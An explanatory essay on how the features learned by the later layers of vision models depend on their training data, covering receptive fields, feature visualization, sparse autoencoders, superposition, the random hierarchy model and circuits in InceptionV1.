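# How the later-layer features of vision models depend on the training data

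## What the layers of an image-trained network detect

An image-recognition network turns the pixels of a picture into an output, such as the name of an object. It does this in a sequence of steps called layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that the early layers, near the pixels, detect edges and curves, while the later ones, near the output, detect things like floppy ears and wheels. Its examples come from InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, about a hundred of which are breeds of dog.

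Detecting floppy ears helps a network tell dog breeds apart. It is unclear whether a network trained on pictures of kitchens and streets would have a detector for them, or whether its edge detectors would also differ. Olah and colleagues suspect that similar features form in most vision models, but they call this speculative and their evidence anecdotal. They had seen a couple of low-level features, such as curve detectors, recur across several network designs and in models trained on photographs of places. They offered no such comparison for ears or wheels. They also report that researchers disagree about whether the later detectors are what they seem, since a unit that appears to detect dogs may only detect the texture of fur.

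### Layers, units and receptive fields

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of numbers, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies every number in the kernel by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. The textbook chapter *Convolutions for Images*, from Dive into Deep Learning, uses a kernel of just two numbers, 1 and −1, side by side. The image is 6 pixels high and 8 wide, white (1) at the left and right with four black columns (0) in the middle. Where the two pixels under the kernel are equal, the products cancel and the output is 0. The output is 1 at the border from white to black and −1 at the border from black to white. This kernel detects only vertical edges, so if the image is turned on its side and its edges run horizontally, every output is 0.

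A real layer has many kernels, and the numbers in them are the network's weights. Each kernel produces its own grid of outputs, called a channel. A channel is a unit (many authors write "neuron"), and its output for an image, or for one position in the image, is its activation. From the second layer on, the kernels run over the channels of the previous layer instead of over pixels, so each unit computes a weighted sum of the activations of earlier units in a small neighbourhood. InceptionV1 then sets negative sums to zero. Without this step, a stack of layers could compute no more than a single weighted sum can.

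A feature is a property of the image that a unit responds to, and a detector is a unit that responds reliably to one nameable thing. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* shows how quickly features change from one layer to the next. Some units in the first layer detect an edge only at exact positions. Units in the second layer combine the outputs of several such units, and respond to an edge of roughly the same orientation even if it shifts a little or its dark and light sides swap.

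Stacking layers also widens the part of the image on which a unit depends. This region is the unit's receptive field. With a kernel of 2×2, a first-layer unit depends on four pixels. A second-layer unit with a kernel of the same size depends on nine. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a general formula for the width r of the field, where k is the width of each layer's kernel and s its stride, the number of positions by which the kernel moves at each step:

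r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

A kernel 7 pixels wide with a stride of 2, followed by a kernel 3 wide, gives a unit a receptive field 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 pixels wide. At the end of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, the field is 195 pixels wide. In the later ResNet-50 it is 483, and in most recent convolutional networks it covers the whole image. These figures overstate the area that matters in practice, because pixels near the centre have more paths to the unit. Luo, Li and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) that influence falls away from the centre in a bell curve that occupies only a fraction of the theoretical field.

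Receptive field size partly explains why early layers detect edges and later layers detect object parts. A unit whose field is 11 pixels wide cannot detect a wheel that is 100 pixels wide. A unit with a large enough field could detect the wheel, but it could equally respond to an ear or a lampshade.

### How training sets the weights

Before training, the weights are random. Dive into Deep Learning uses the two-number kernel to show how training makes them useful. The book starts with random values, applies the kernel to the black-and-white image and measures the squared difference between the output and the correct map of edges. It then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect this error, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. The error is 16.5 after two rounds and 0.27 after ten, by which point the kernel is 1.04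 and −0.93, close to the 1 and −1 that a person would have chosen.

In this exercise the authors supplied the edge map as the right answer. A network that learns to classify photographs receives only the correct class for each picture, say "beagle", and the same procedure adjusts the weights in all the layers at once so that "beagle" scores higher next time. Nobody specifies an edge detector or an ear detector. What the intermediate layers come to detect depends on the random starting weights, the design of the network, the procedure, and the pictures and labels.

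### Vision transformers

Most current vision models are transformers rather than convolutional networks. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, which cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A 224×224-pixel image gives 196 patches, and each list has 768 numbers in the smallest standard version. In each layer, self-attention adds to every patch's list a weighted mix of information from all the patches, with weights that depend on how well the patches match by a learned measure. A small network then processes each list separately. The entries in these lists correspond to the units of a convolutional network. Since any patch can draw on any other, even a first-layer unit may depend on the whole image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which attention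 gathers information, which they compare to a receptive field. In the lowest layers, some of the parallel attention steps already spanned most of the image while others stayed local, and the distance increased with depth. Vision transformers thus tend to learn the progression from local to wide that the architecture imposes on convolutional networks.

### Finding what a unit responds to

The simplest way to find out what a unit detects is to run a large collection of images through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most strongly. If they all show wheels, the unit is probably a wheel detector. But wheels appear alongside tyres, road surfaces and car doors, and it may not be possible to tell from the photographs alone which of these activates the unit.

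Feature visualization gets around this by making an image instead of searching for one. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a procedure that starts from random noise, computes which changes to the pixels would raise the unit's activation, makes those changes and repeats. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation. Without restrictions, the procedure tends to produce fine-grained noise that resembles no photograph, so researchers penalise such noise, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly between steps so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes remain.

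The results still need checking. For one unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1, the procedure produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Generating several images and requiring them to differ produced some without eyes, and the photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. The unit responds mostly to fur. Anyone who looked only at the first image would have mistaken this texture detector for a detector of an object part, and claims about later layers often depend on that distinction.

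Some units respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic and attribute many of them to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. In one layer of InceptionV1, they found a unit that detects cars; in the next layer, the car feature is spread over several units that mostly detect dogs. This does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture. If this explanation is right, the training set affects how features share units as well as which features form, because it determines what appears together.

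Where features share units, the thing to look for is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in a layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that searches for such directions without anyone naming them in advance. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained them on the patch activations of vision transformers. The autoencoder converts a patch's activations x into a much longer list f of candidate features, none of them negative, and then tries to rebuild x by adding up one direction per candidate, each in proportion to its entry in f. Training minimises

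‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f),

where x̂ is the rebuilt version. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, and the second pushes most entries of f to zero, so that only a few candidates are active for any patch. The number λ sets the balance between them. One of these autoencoders had 24,576 candidates.

Stevens and colleagues interpret each candidate from the images that activate it most strongly. This brings back the problem of wheels and road surfaces, but they can also test the interpretation by changing one entry of f, rebuilding the activations and comparing the model's outputs before and after. Suppressing a "sand" feature this way changed how a model labelled the sand in a scene but not how it labelled the other elements.

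It is not settled how often such candidate features correspond to something a person would recognise. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained autoencoders in 27 combinations of autoencoder type, vision model and image set. All of them reconstructed the activations well, accounting for 89% to 99% of the variance. To score the meaning of a feature, they gave a language model captions of image patches together with the feature's activations, then asked it to guess the concept and predict the activations on other images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the combinations. Captions lose visual detail, so the test itself may explain part of the shortfall. A more worrying result is that the usual measures of interpretability did not agree with this score or, for the most part,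 with one another.

### ImageNet, Places and web collections

Much of the research on training sets compares ImageNet with Places, two families of photographs. ImageNet is object-centred, and each label names the main object in the image. Its standard form has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Places is scene-centred, with labels for kinds of place, such as a bedroom or a street. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) uses two versions of Places. Places205 has 2.4 million images in 205 classes, and Places365 has 1.6 million in 365. The paper names units automatically by matching their active regions to concepts that people have marked in images. A photograph labelled "bedroom" will usually contain a bed and a lamp, but neither object is labelled, so any bed detector in a Places network forms without a label for beds.

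Current models learn from far larger collections gathered from the web. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes it as arguably the default vision component for language models that accept images. DINOv2 learns from images alone. Neither model has a fixed list of classes showing what its training set contains, so it is harder to trace a detector back to the data.

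### Four meanings of "training data"

The training data of two networks can differ in at least four ways. The images may show different things, such as dogs for one network and bedrooms for the other. The same images may have different labels. For example, a photograph of a dog on a sofa could be labeled "beagle", "dog" or "living room". The number of images may also differ, and so may their variety, since a thousand photographs of one car are less varied than one photograph each of a thousand cars.

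Few comparisons between networks isolate the effect of a single property of the training data. ImageNet and Places205 differ in what their images show, how they are labeled and how many there are, and probably in how varied they are. Places205 and Places365 share the same subject matter but differ in their labels and number of images.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested the effect of the number of images more cleanly. They trained models with the same settings on random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million images from JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million, and on the full collection. Random selection keeps the mix of subjects and labels roughly constant, though a small sample will contain fewer rare things. With 9 million images, a vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of similar computing cost, but with 90 million or more it did better. However, they measured accuracy,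 which doesn't show which detectors a network has gained or lost.

Another factor is the training objective, the quantity that training optimises, such as the share of correct class labels or the match between images and captions. The same images can be used with many objectives. Zhou and colleagues examined versions of AlexNet trained on ImageNet or Places labels, and eleven others whose objectives needed no human labels, such as restoring colour to grey pictures or solving image puzzles. Changing the objective sometimes means changing the data too, since putting video frames in order, for example, requires video.

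Stevens and colleagues found a feature in CLIP that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. The closest feature they could find in DINOv2 also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. They attribute the difference to CLIP's training on language, which is plausible because captions often name countries. But the two models also learned from different collections of images, and captions serve both as labels and as part of CLIP's training objective. The comparison therefore cannot establish whether the images, the labels or the objective produced the Brazil feature.

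## Theory: why edges come first and what decides which object parts follow

Theorists use a simplified description of images and training to work out which features should form, rather than comparing existing models. They have a fairly solid explanation for why almost any collection of photographs produces edge detectors. Their account of which object parts follow is looser, but it yields predictions about the training set.

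### Why photographs of almost anything yield edge detectors

The classic explanation comes from research on the brain. In mammals, many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to an edge at a particular position, orientation and scale. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, proposed that such detectors arise from describing each image with as few active elements as possible. They approximate a patch of an image, I, by adding up small patterns φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each multiplied by a coefficient a₁, a₂ and so on. The patterns stay the same for all images, while the coefficients change from one image to the next. Training looks for the patterns and coefficients that minimise

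E = Σ over pixels (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active coefficients, with σ as a scaling constant. They play the same roles in a sparse autoencoder, which, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) points out, applies this idea to a network's activations instead of to pixels. Olshausen and Field tried several functions for S, including |x| and log(1 + x²), with similar results. All of them give a smaller penalty when activity is concentrated in a few coefficients. With S = |x| and σ = 1, two coefficients of 1 give a penalty of 2, while a single coefficient of 1.41, which has the same sum of squares, gives a penalty of 1.41.

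The solution resembles edges because a small patch of a photograph is often a smooth surface with perhaps one border running through it. Building that border pixel by pixel takes many coefficients. So does building it from stripes that cross the whole patch, because the stripes have to cancel out everywhere else. A pattern shaped like a short piece of edge, in the right place and at the right angle, can represent most of the border with one coefficient.

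Olshausen and Field trained 192 initially random patterns on patches of 16×16 pixels. After about 400,000 presentations, the vast majority of the patterns were oriented, confined to a small area and tuned to a particular scale. The patches came from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest, so edge detectors evidently do not require a varied training set.

Edge detectors emerge only if the training images contain edges. When Olshausen and Field used artificial images made of scattered bright pixels, their procedure learned single pixels, and with images made of a few overlaid gratings, it learned gratings. They also tried principal components analysis, which uses only correlations between pairs of pixels. It produced patterns that extended across the whole patch and looked the same for photographs as for noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail. Edge detectors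 therefore come from structure in photographs that pairwise correlations don't capture.

A classifier does not reconstruct its input and is not usually penalised for active units, so this explanation applies to it only by analogy, though the analogy is close. First layers trained on natural images tend to learn oriented edge filters and blobs of colour, according to *Convergent Learning* (2015). (The 1996 patches recorded only brightness, so the 1996 result does not explain the colour blobs.) In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) found that AlexNet's first-layer filters looked like those produced by independent component analysis. This method looks for weighted sums of pixels whose values depart as far as possible from a bell curve. An edge filter has this property because its output is near zero on most patches and large on a few. In three networks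 trained on ImageNet, the departure from a bell curve rose sharply between the 1,000th and the 10,000th training step. They also inspected AlexNet's filters during training, and its edge filters appeared in the same period.

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, present evidence that edge detectors don't form mainly because they help with recognising objects. They measured how sensitive a first layer is to each spatial frequency, from slow changes in brightness to fine detail. Trained networks were most sensitive to intermediate frequencies, whether they were trained on images of everyday objects or celebrities' faces. Networks with different random starting weights had almost identical sensitivity profiles, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. When Chowers and Weiss assigned the labels at random, so that no feature could help with recognising real categories,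 the profiles still correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those from the true labels. Deep networks also performed about as well with a first layer of fixed random filters as with a trained one.

Their explanation is that the procedure of training responds to the statistics of the images themselves. For a simple network with no step that sets negative values to zero, they derive the first layer's sensitivity to frequency component i:

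eᵢ ∝ [1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ] / λᵢ

In this formula λᵢ² is the average squared strength of the component in the training patches (unrelated to the λ above), η is the size of each training step and t is the number of steps. Early in training, the sensitivity is roughly proportional to λᵢ, which favours the gradual changes in brightness that dominate photographs. With unlimited training it approaches 1/λᵢ, which favours fine detail. If training stops in between, the sensitivity peaks at intermediate frequencies. If the labels are uncorrelated with the individual components, they do not appear in the formula. With t chosen to fit, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.9 or more with the profiles of real networks.

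Chowers and Weiss also broke the condition on labels by sorting photographs into ten classes according to how much of one frequency component each contained. As expected, the first layer's frequency profile no longer resembled the one from random labels. Their experiments show that this profile otherwise hardly depends on subject or labels, but their measure does not distinguish an oriented edge from other patterns with the same frequencies. The evidence that the filters are edges comes from looking at them.

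### Why object parts need later layers

Edges come first partly because early layers have small receptive fields. Under the formula in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a stack of n 3×3 layers with a stride of 1 has a receptive field 2n + 1 pixels wide, so covering a wheel 100 pixels wide would take 50 layers. With a stride of 2 in every layer, the field grows to 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and then 127 pixels, so six layers are enough.

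The region that most affects a unit's output grows more slowly than its full receptive field. For a stack of n layers with kernels k pixels wide, a stride of 1 and equal weights, Luo and colleagues show that influence spreads around the centre with a standard deviation of √(n(k² − 1)/12) pixels. For fifty 3×3 layers this is just under 6 pixels, so most of the influence comes from a region about 23 pixels wide, although the full field is 101 pixels wide. Training can enlarge this region, and strides above 1 enlarge it greatly.

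Receptive field size cannot be the only reason edges come first, because a vision transformer has access to the whole image from its first layer. The other reason is that complex features are easier to build from simpler ones. A wheel may be large or small, spoked or solid, and seen from the front or at an angle. A single weighted sum of pixels cannot in general respond to all of these versions and nothing else. If earlier layers already detect arcs and spokes, a later unit can detect wheels by combining those features with a few weights, and other units can use the same arcs to detect plates or eyes.

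### How many images a hierarchy of parts requires

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model to study composition precisely. The model is a recipe for artificial data, in which strings of symbols stand in for images. It replaces a class label with s high-level features, each of these with s features of the next level down, and so on for L levels, which gives a string of sᴸ symbols. Each label or feature has m alternative replacements, which are synonyms, much as several arrangements of edges can all depict an ear. The rules are drawn at random and then kept fixed, and no two features may share an arrangement.

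A network learns to work back from the string to the label. The number of training examples it needs is roughly

P* ≃ n_c · mᴸ,

where n_c is the number of classes, m the number of synonyms for each feature and L the number of levels. P* is the size of the training set at which errors on new examples fall below a tenth of the rate for guessing. With ten classes, ten synonyms, three levels and s = 2, each string has eight symbols. There are 100 million possible strings, and by the formula a deep network needs about 10,000 of them. A network with only two layers needs a number proportional to the total.

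The formula comes from comparing a signal with sampling noise. Two synonyms occur equally often in each class, because the same higher-level feature produces both. Arrangements that are not synonyms usually occur at different rates in a given class, and these differences are the signal. If v is the number of different features at each level, their relative size is about 1/√(mᴸ/(mv)). The noise is the chance fluctuation in counts from a training set of P examples, which has a relative size of about 1/√(P/(n_c·mv)). Setting the two equal gives P = n_c · mᴸ. With more examples than this, the signal exceeds the noise, and a layer can learn to treat synonyms as one symbol. The next layer then receives a shorter string and can do the same.

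Cagnetta and colleagues checked that trained networks work this way by swapping synonyms in the input and measuring how much each layer's activations changed. Swapping low-level synonyms hardly changed the activations from the second layer on, and each further layer became insensitive to synonyms one level higher. All levels reached this state at about the same training set size, so in this model simple features appear in earlier layers but do not need fewer examples than complex ones.

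In another experiment, they changed the rules so that every low-level arrangement was equally common in all classes. The hierarchy remained, and a string still determined its label, but deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. It seems that a classifier can discover parts only if the parts are individually correlated with the labels. Parts in photographs often are correlated with labels, as beds are with the label "bedroom".

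When the model first appeared, the formula was supported by experiments and an approximate argument. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that a deep convolutional network can learn such data from about mᴸ examples. The proof covers a network trained one layer at a time, with connections that match the hierarchy. Ordinary training adjusts all layers together, and nobody knows the hierarchy of a photograph in advance.

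How well the model describes real images is less clear. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms. This gives an estimate of 1,000 to 30,000 training images, comparable to what modern networks need. But the range is wide and the synonyms in a photograph cannot be counted, so this is more a plausibility check than a test. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) offers a more direct comparison, using image generators that learn to remove noise. For hierarchical data, theory predicts that the restored image abruptly changes class once the added noise passes a certain level, while low-level features from the original can reappear in the new image. Generators trained on ImageNet behaved this way.

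The original model also makes all valid images equally likely, as *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) notes, so it contains no rare parts. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, add them by letting some alternatives occur more often than others. The number of examples needed to learn an alternative that is chosen a fraction f of the time becomes

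P ≃ n_c · mᴸ⁻¹ / f.

In the example above, learning an alternative chosen one time in ten still takes 10,000 examples, but learning one chosen one time in a hundred takes 100,000. If a few alternatives are common and many are rare, the model learns the task gradually, because each increase in data lets it learn a few more of the rare ones. For example, if the frequency of the k-th most common alternative falls as 1/k², quadrupling a large training set halves the error.

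### Which features are worth learning

A feature can be common and still be of no use. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, study how frequency and usefulness together determine what a network with limited room represents. Their network receives a list of features x, compresses it into a shorter list h = Wx and tries to recover the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero and b is a list of learned constants. Training minimises

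L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

The first sum runs over the training examples and the second over the features. The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which determines how much an error in that feature adds to the loss. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a floppy-ear detector might be one of the most important features for a network trained on ImageNet.

Frequency affects the loss because the loss is summed over examples. Suppose a feature of importance I is present in a fraction p of them, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a network always outputs zero for this feature, the average loss is I·p/3, since the mean square of the strength is 1/3 when the feature is present. Ignoring a feature of importance 1 that appears in 1% of images therefore adds as much loss as ignoring one of importance 0.1 that appears in 10%. Some later work merges importance and frequency. *Superposition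 Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses frequency alone, while *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) treats importance as a feature's overall value for reducing the loss, which reflects how frequent, predictive and relevant to the task it is.

Against this benefit stands the cost of sharing room. If Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, the loss of a simpler version of the network, without the ReLU, is approximately

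Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ over i ≠ j of Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)².

The first term falls as more features are represented. The second rises when two features' directions overlap, because each feature then interferes with the recovery of the other. The ReLU can filter out some of this interference, and the interference matters less when features rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a network that has two dimensions in which to represent five features of differing importance. When all features are always present, the network gives the two most important features a dimension each and ignores the rest. When each feature is absent from 80% of examples, it represents four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five. Rarity thus reduces the benefit of learning a feature but makes it easier for features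 to share dimensions.

A feature can be missing, share a dimension with other features or have a dimension to itself, and small changes in importance or frequency can switch it abruptly from one state to another. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) explains the switch in terms of marginal benefit, the reduction in loss from giving a feature slightly more of the model's capacity. A feature whose marginal benefit is always below that of competing features gets no capacity.

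In these toy models the researchers choose the features and their importance by hand. In a real classifier, importance depends on the labels. As an invented example, suppose that 12% of the images in a training set show dogs, that each dog is labelled with its breed, and that ear shape divides the breeds into two equally common halves. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, and ruling out half of the equally likely breeds reduces it by one bit. Once the network has recognised a dog, ear shape can therefore reduce the loss on that image by up to one bit. It doesn't reduce the loss on the other 88% of images, so the average reduction is at most 0.12 × 1 = 0.12 bits per image. The average will be lower if the ears are often hidden, or if the muzzle and coat already identify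 the breed.

If all dogs instead share the label "dog", ear shape supplies 0 bits for telling dogs apart, even though the images are the same. Ears could still supply some of the roughly 0.53 bits per image needed to tell dogs from other things in this training set. But a detector for this purpose doesn't have to separate floppy ears from pointed ones, and fur might work just as well.

### What should happen when the training set changes

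The theories predict that the early layers depend little on the training data. A network trained on kitchens should have much the same edge detectors as one trained on dogs, and relabelling the images should make little difference. The early layers should change more when the images lack ordinary edges, like the artificial gratings of Olshausen and Field, or when the labels depend on low-level properties of the image.

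The later layers should be much more sensitive to the training data than the early ones. Removing all the dogs from a training set should eliminate detectors for parts that only dogs have, while detectors for parts that dogs share with cats or wolves may survive. Removing only the breed labels should first weaken detectors for differences between breeds. A network trained on scenes should form detectors for objects that help identify the scene, even if those objects have no labels of their own. Adding more images of the same kind should produce detectors for rarer parts, as long as the network has room for them.

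The prediction about labels applies only to training that uses them. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart also consider networks that predict the last symbol of a string from the others. These networks can discover the hierarchy without labels, from correlations within the string. By the same reasoning, merging the dog-breed labels should have no effect on a model like DINOv2, which learns from images alone. None of these theoretical models has a separate quantity for the variety of the training data, although the diversity hypothesis makes variety a condition for interpretable features to form.

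These predictions give the direction of a change but not its size. For photographs, nobody knows how many levels or synonyms there are, or how important each feature is. Real features are also correlated with one another, unlike those in the toy models, and a deep network may compute the same feature in several layers. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), it is still unknown how much such a network can represent across all its layers. Tests are also hard to interpret because features may share units. If the floppy-ear unit disappears after a change in the data, the network may have stopped representing floppy ears, or it may have spread that feature over several units, as InceptionV1 appears to do with cars.

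## Inspecting trained networks: how part detectors are built and when they appear

The theories of composition use simplified data and networks. In a real network, researchers can look for composition directly because they can read every weight. Activity in one unit raises the activation of a later unit if the weight between them is positive, and lowers it if the weight is negative. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying the units of InceptionV1 and traced how some of them connect. They call a group of features and the weights between them a circuit.

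### From lines to circles

The third layer of InceptionV1 contains line detectors and detectors for very small curves, both with strong weights from the edge detectors in the previous layer. The fourth layer has detectors for larger curves. The fifth layer, mixed3b, has a family of units that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each tuned to a different orientation.

These units have kernels of 5×5, so the connection from an early curve detector to a full one is a grid of 25 weights, one for each relative position. If the two units respond to curves at the same angle, the positive weights in the grid themselves form a curve, and the weights around it are negative or close to zero. The full detector is therefore most active when the early detector finds short arcs all the way along a longer one. Early detectors for curves that bend the opposite way have negative weights in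 the same places. For a full detector at another angle, the whole arrangement is the same but rotated. (The grids merge two steps of the computation and ignore the removal of negative values in between, so they are slightly simplified.)

The very small curve detectors in the third layer also feed units for small circles in the fourth layer, and the full curve detectors feed units for larger circles, spirals and rounded surfaces. The network thus reuses the same curve detectors for many shapes instead of needing separate ones for each, which is the advantage that composition offers in theory.

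### Cars and dog heads

Mixed4c, the eighth of InceptionV1's twelve main layers, contains a unit that detects cars. The unit has positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its kernel and from wheel detectors in the lower part. It therefore activates more for windows above wheels than for wheels above windows.

InceptionV1's circuit for dog heads spans four layers. In the first three, it has separate sets of units for heads facing left and heads facing right, and the two sets mirror each other. Each set has negative weights to the other, so signs of a head facing left lower the activation of the units for heads facing right. Units in the fourth layer have positive weights from both sets and respond to a dog's head facing either way.

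Position matters here as well. Units for a head with a neck attached have positive weights from head detectors only on the side where the head belongs. Where the two sets merge, the positive weights extend from the centre in different directions for the two orientations, so the snouts end up at the same point. A much simpler circuit could have responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced the more elaborate one. They add that some connections bypass the two pathways and run from the parts straight to the later head detectors.

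They attribute the large number of dog units to the task, since a network trained on ImageNet has to distinguish about a hundred breeds. The invented example of floppy and pointed ears rests on the same reasoning. But they inferred this from one network without testing it. About a tenth of ImageNet's classes are dogs, so InceptionV1 might have formed nearly as many dog units simply because so many of its training images show dogs, whatever their labels. To test the explanation, one would have to retrain the same network twice, once without the dogs and once with all the breeds under a single label, and compare the units.

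The progression seen in InceptionV1 also appears in a network similar to AlexNet, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They ran a real photograph through the network, kept the activation of one unit, set all the others in its layer to zero and ran the layers in reverse, back to the pixels. The result shows which pattern in the photograph produced the activation. Second-layer units responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and third-layer units to textures such as mesh, or to text. Fourth-layer units responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer units to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs in various poses. This network was also trained on ImageNet, so its dog units don't show whether the images or the labels are responsible for them.

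Zeiler and Fergus also checked whether a network responds to the same part in a similar way across different pictures. In five photographs of dogs facing the camera, they covered the left eye, the right eye, the nose or a random patch. They then compared which activations rose and which fell for each pair of photographs, with a lower score meaning closer agreement. In the fifth layer, the scores were 0.067 and 0.069 for the eyes, 0.079 for the nose and 0.107 for random patches, so covering an eye or the nose had a more consistent effect than covering a random patch. In the seventh layer, the scores were nearly equal, at about 0.069 for the eyes and nose and 0.073 for random patches. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may be separating breeds. Five photographs are too few to put much weight on the exact figures.

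### Testing whether a unit detects what it seems to detect

Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence for the curve detectors. Feature visualization produced images of curves. Photographs that activated the units strongly showed curves at the expected angle, and those that activated them moderately showed less perfect curves or slightly wrong angles. The units responded to drawn curves on various backgrounds, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph, one unit's activation fell as its neighbour's in the family rose.

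The remaining tests use the weights. The incoming weights amount to a procedure for finding curves, and the outgoing weights connect to units for shapes that contain curves. The researchers also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original. They acknowledge that a unit could still respond to something else, as long as those responses are rare or weak.

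Some of these tests take a lot of work for later layers. A convincing dog's head is harder to draw than a curve at any angle, although a three-dimensional model can supply views from different sides. The evidence for the dog and car detectors comes mainly from feature visualizations, photographs and weights.

Sceptics suspect that such units respond only to a texture, such as fur. Experiments in which shape and texture conflict support this suspicion by showing that some networks rely heavily on texture. The weights are partial evidence against it, because they make the units' responses depend on how parts are arranged, such as which side the neck is on or whether windows are above wheels. A unit that detected only fur or shiny surfaces would not need to depend on this. However, this argument assumes that the earlier units are correctly labelled. If the "window" units respond to any dark,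 glossy patch, then the car unit responds to such a patch above something round.

Covering parts of a photograph is a more direct check. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square hid the dog's face, the most active unit in the fifth layer became much less active and the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped. With the face hidden and the ball in view, the network classified the picture as "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active unit responded to the lettering on the bodywork, while the classification depended most on a wheel. The photographs that most activated another unit had little in common, and the method showed that the unit was responding to the grass in the background. The obvious object in a photograph may therefore not be what activates a unit, though a few examples cannot show how often this happens.

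Another worry is that researchers may see meaning where there is none. Earlier work had reported that random weighted combinations of units looked as meaningful as the units. Zhou and colleagues tested this on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205. They applied a random rotation, which replaces the layer's 256 units with 256 mixtures of them without losing any information. They then used network dissection to count how many different concepts had a matching unit, and found 80% fewer after the rotation.

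The rotation made almost no difference to accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers of an AlexNet trained on Places365, accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. An accurate network therefore doesn't need meaningful units. Training tends to align features with single units, even though mixtures would work about as well for classification.

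### How reliable feature visualizations are

If wheel and ear detectors get their names partly from feature visualizations, it matters a great deal how reliable those visualizations are. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well they help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw example images that activated a unit of InceptionV1 very strongly and others that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time when the examples were feature visualizations and 92% of the time when the examples were ImageNet photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered faster with the photographs.

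The advantage of photographs over visualizations held in most layers, for experts as much as for lay people, and for units that earlier researchers had picked as especially easy to interpret. When participants saw only one strongly activating example instead of nine, accuracy fell to 65% for visualizations and 73% for photographs.

Defenders of feature visualization can reply that this task doesn't measure the method's main advantage, which is that it leaves out things that merely appear alongside the feature. A participant who mistakes a wheel detector for a road detector will still choose the right photograph, because the new pictures of wheels contain roads too. The task has to change part of a picture to separate what activates the detector from what merely appears with it.

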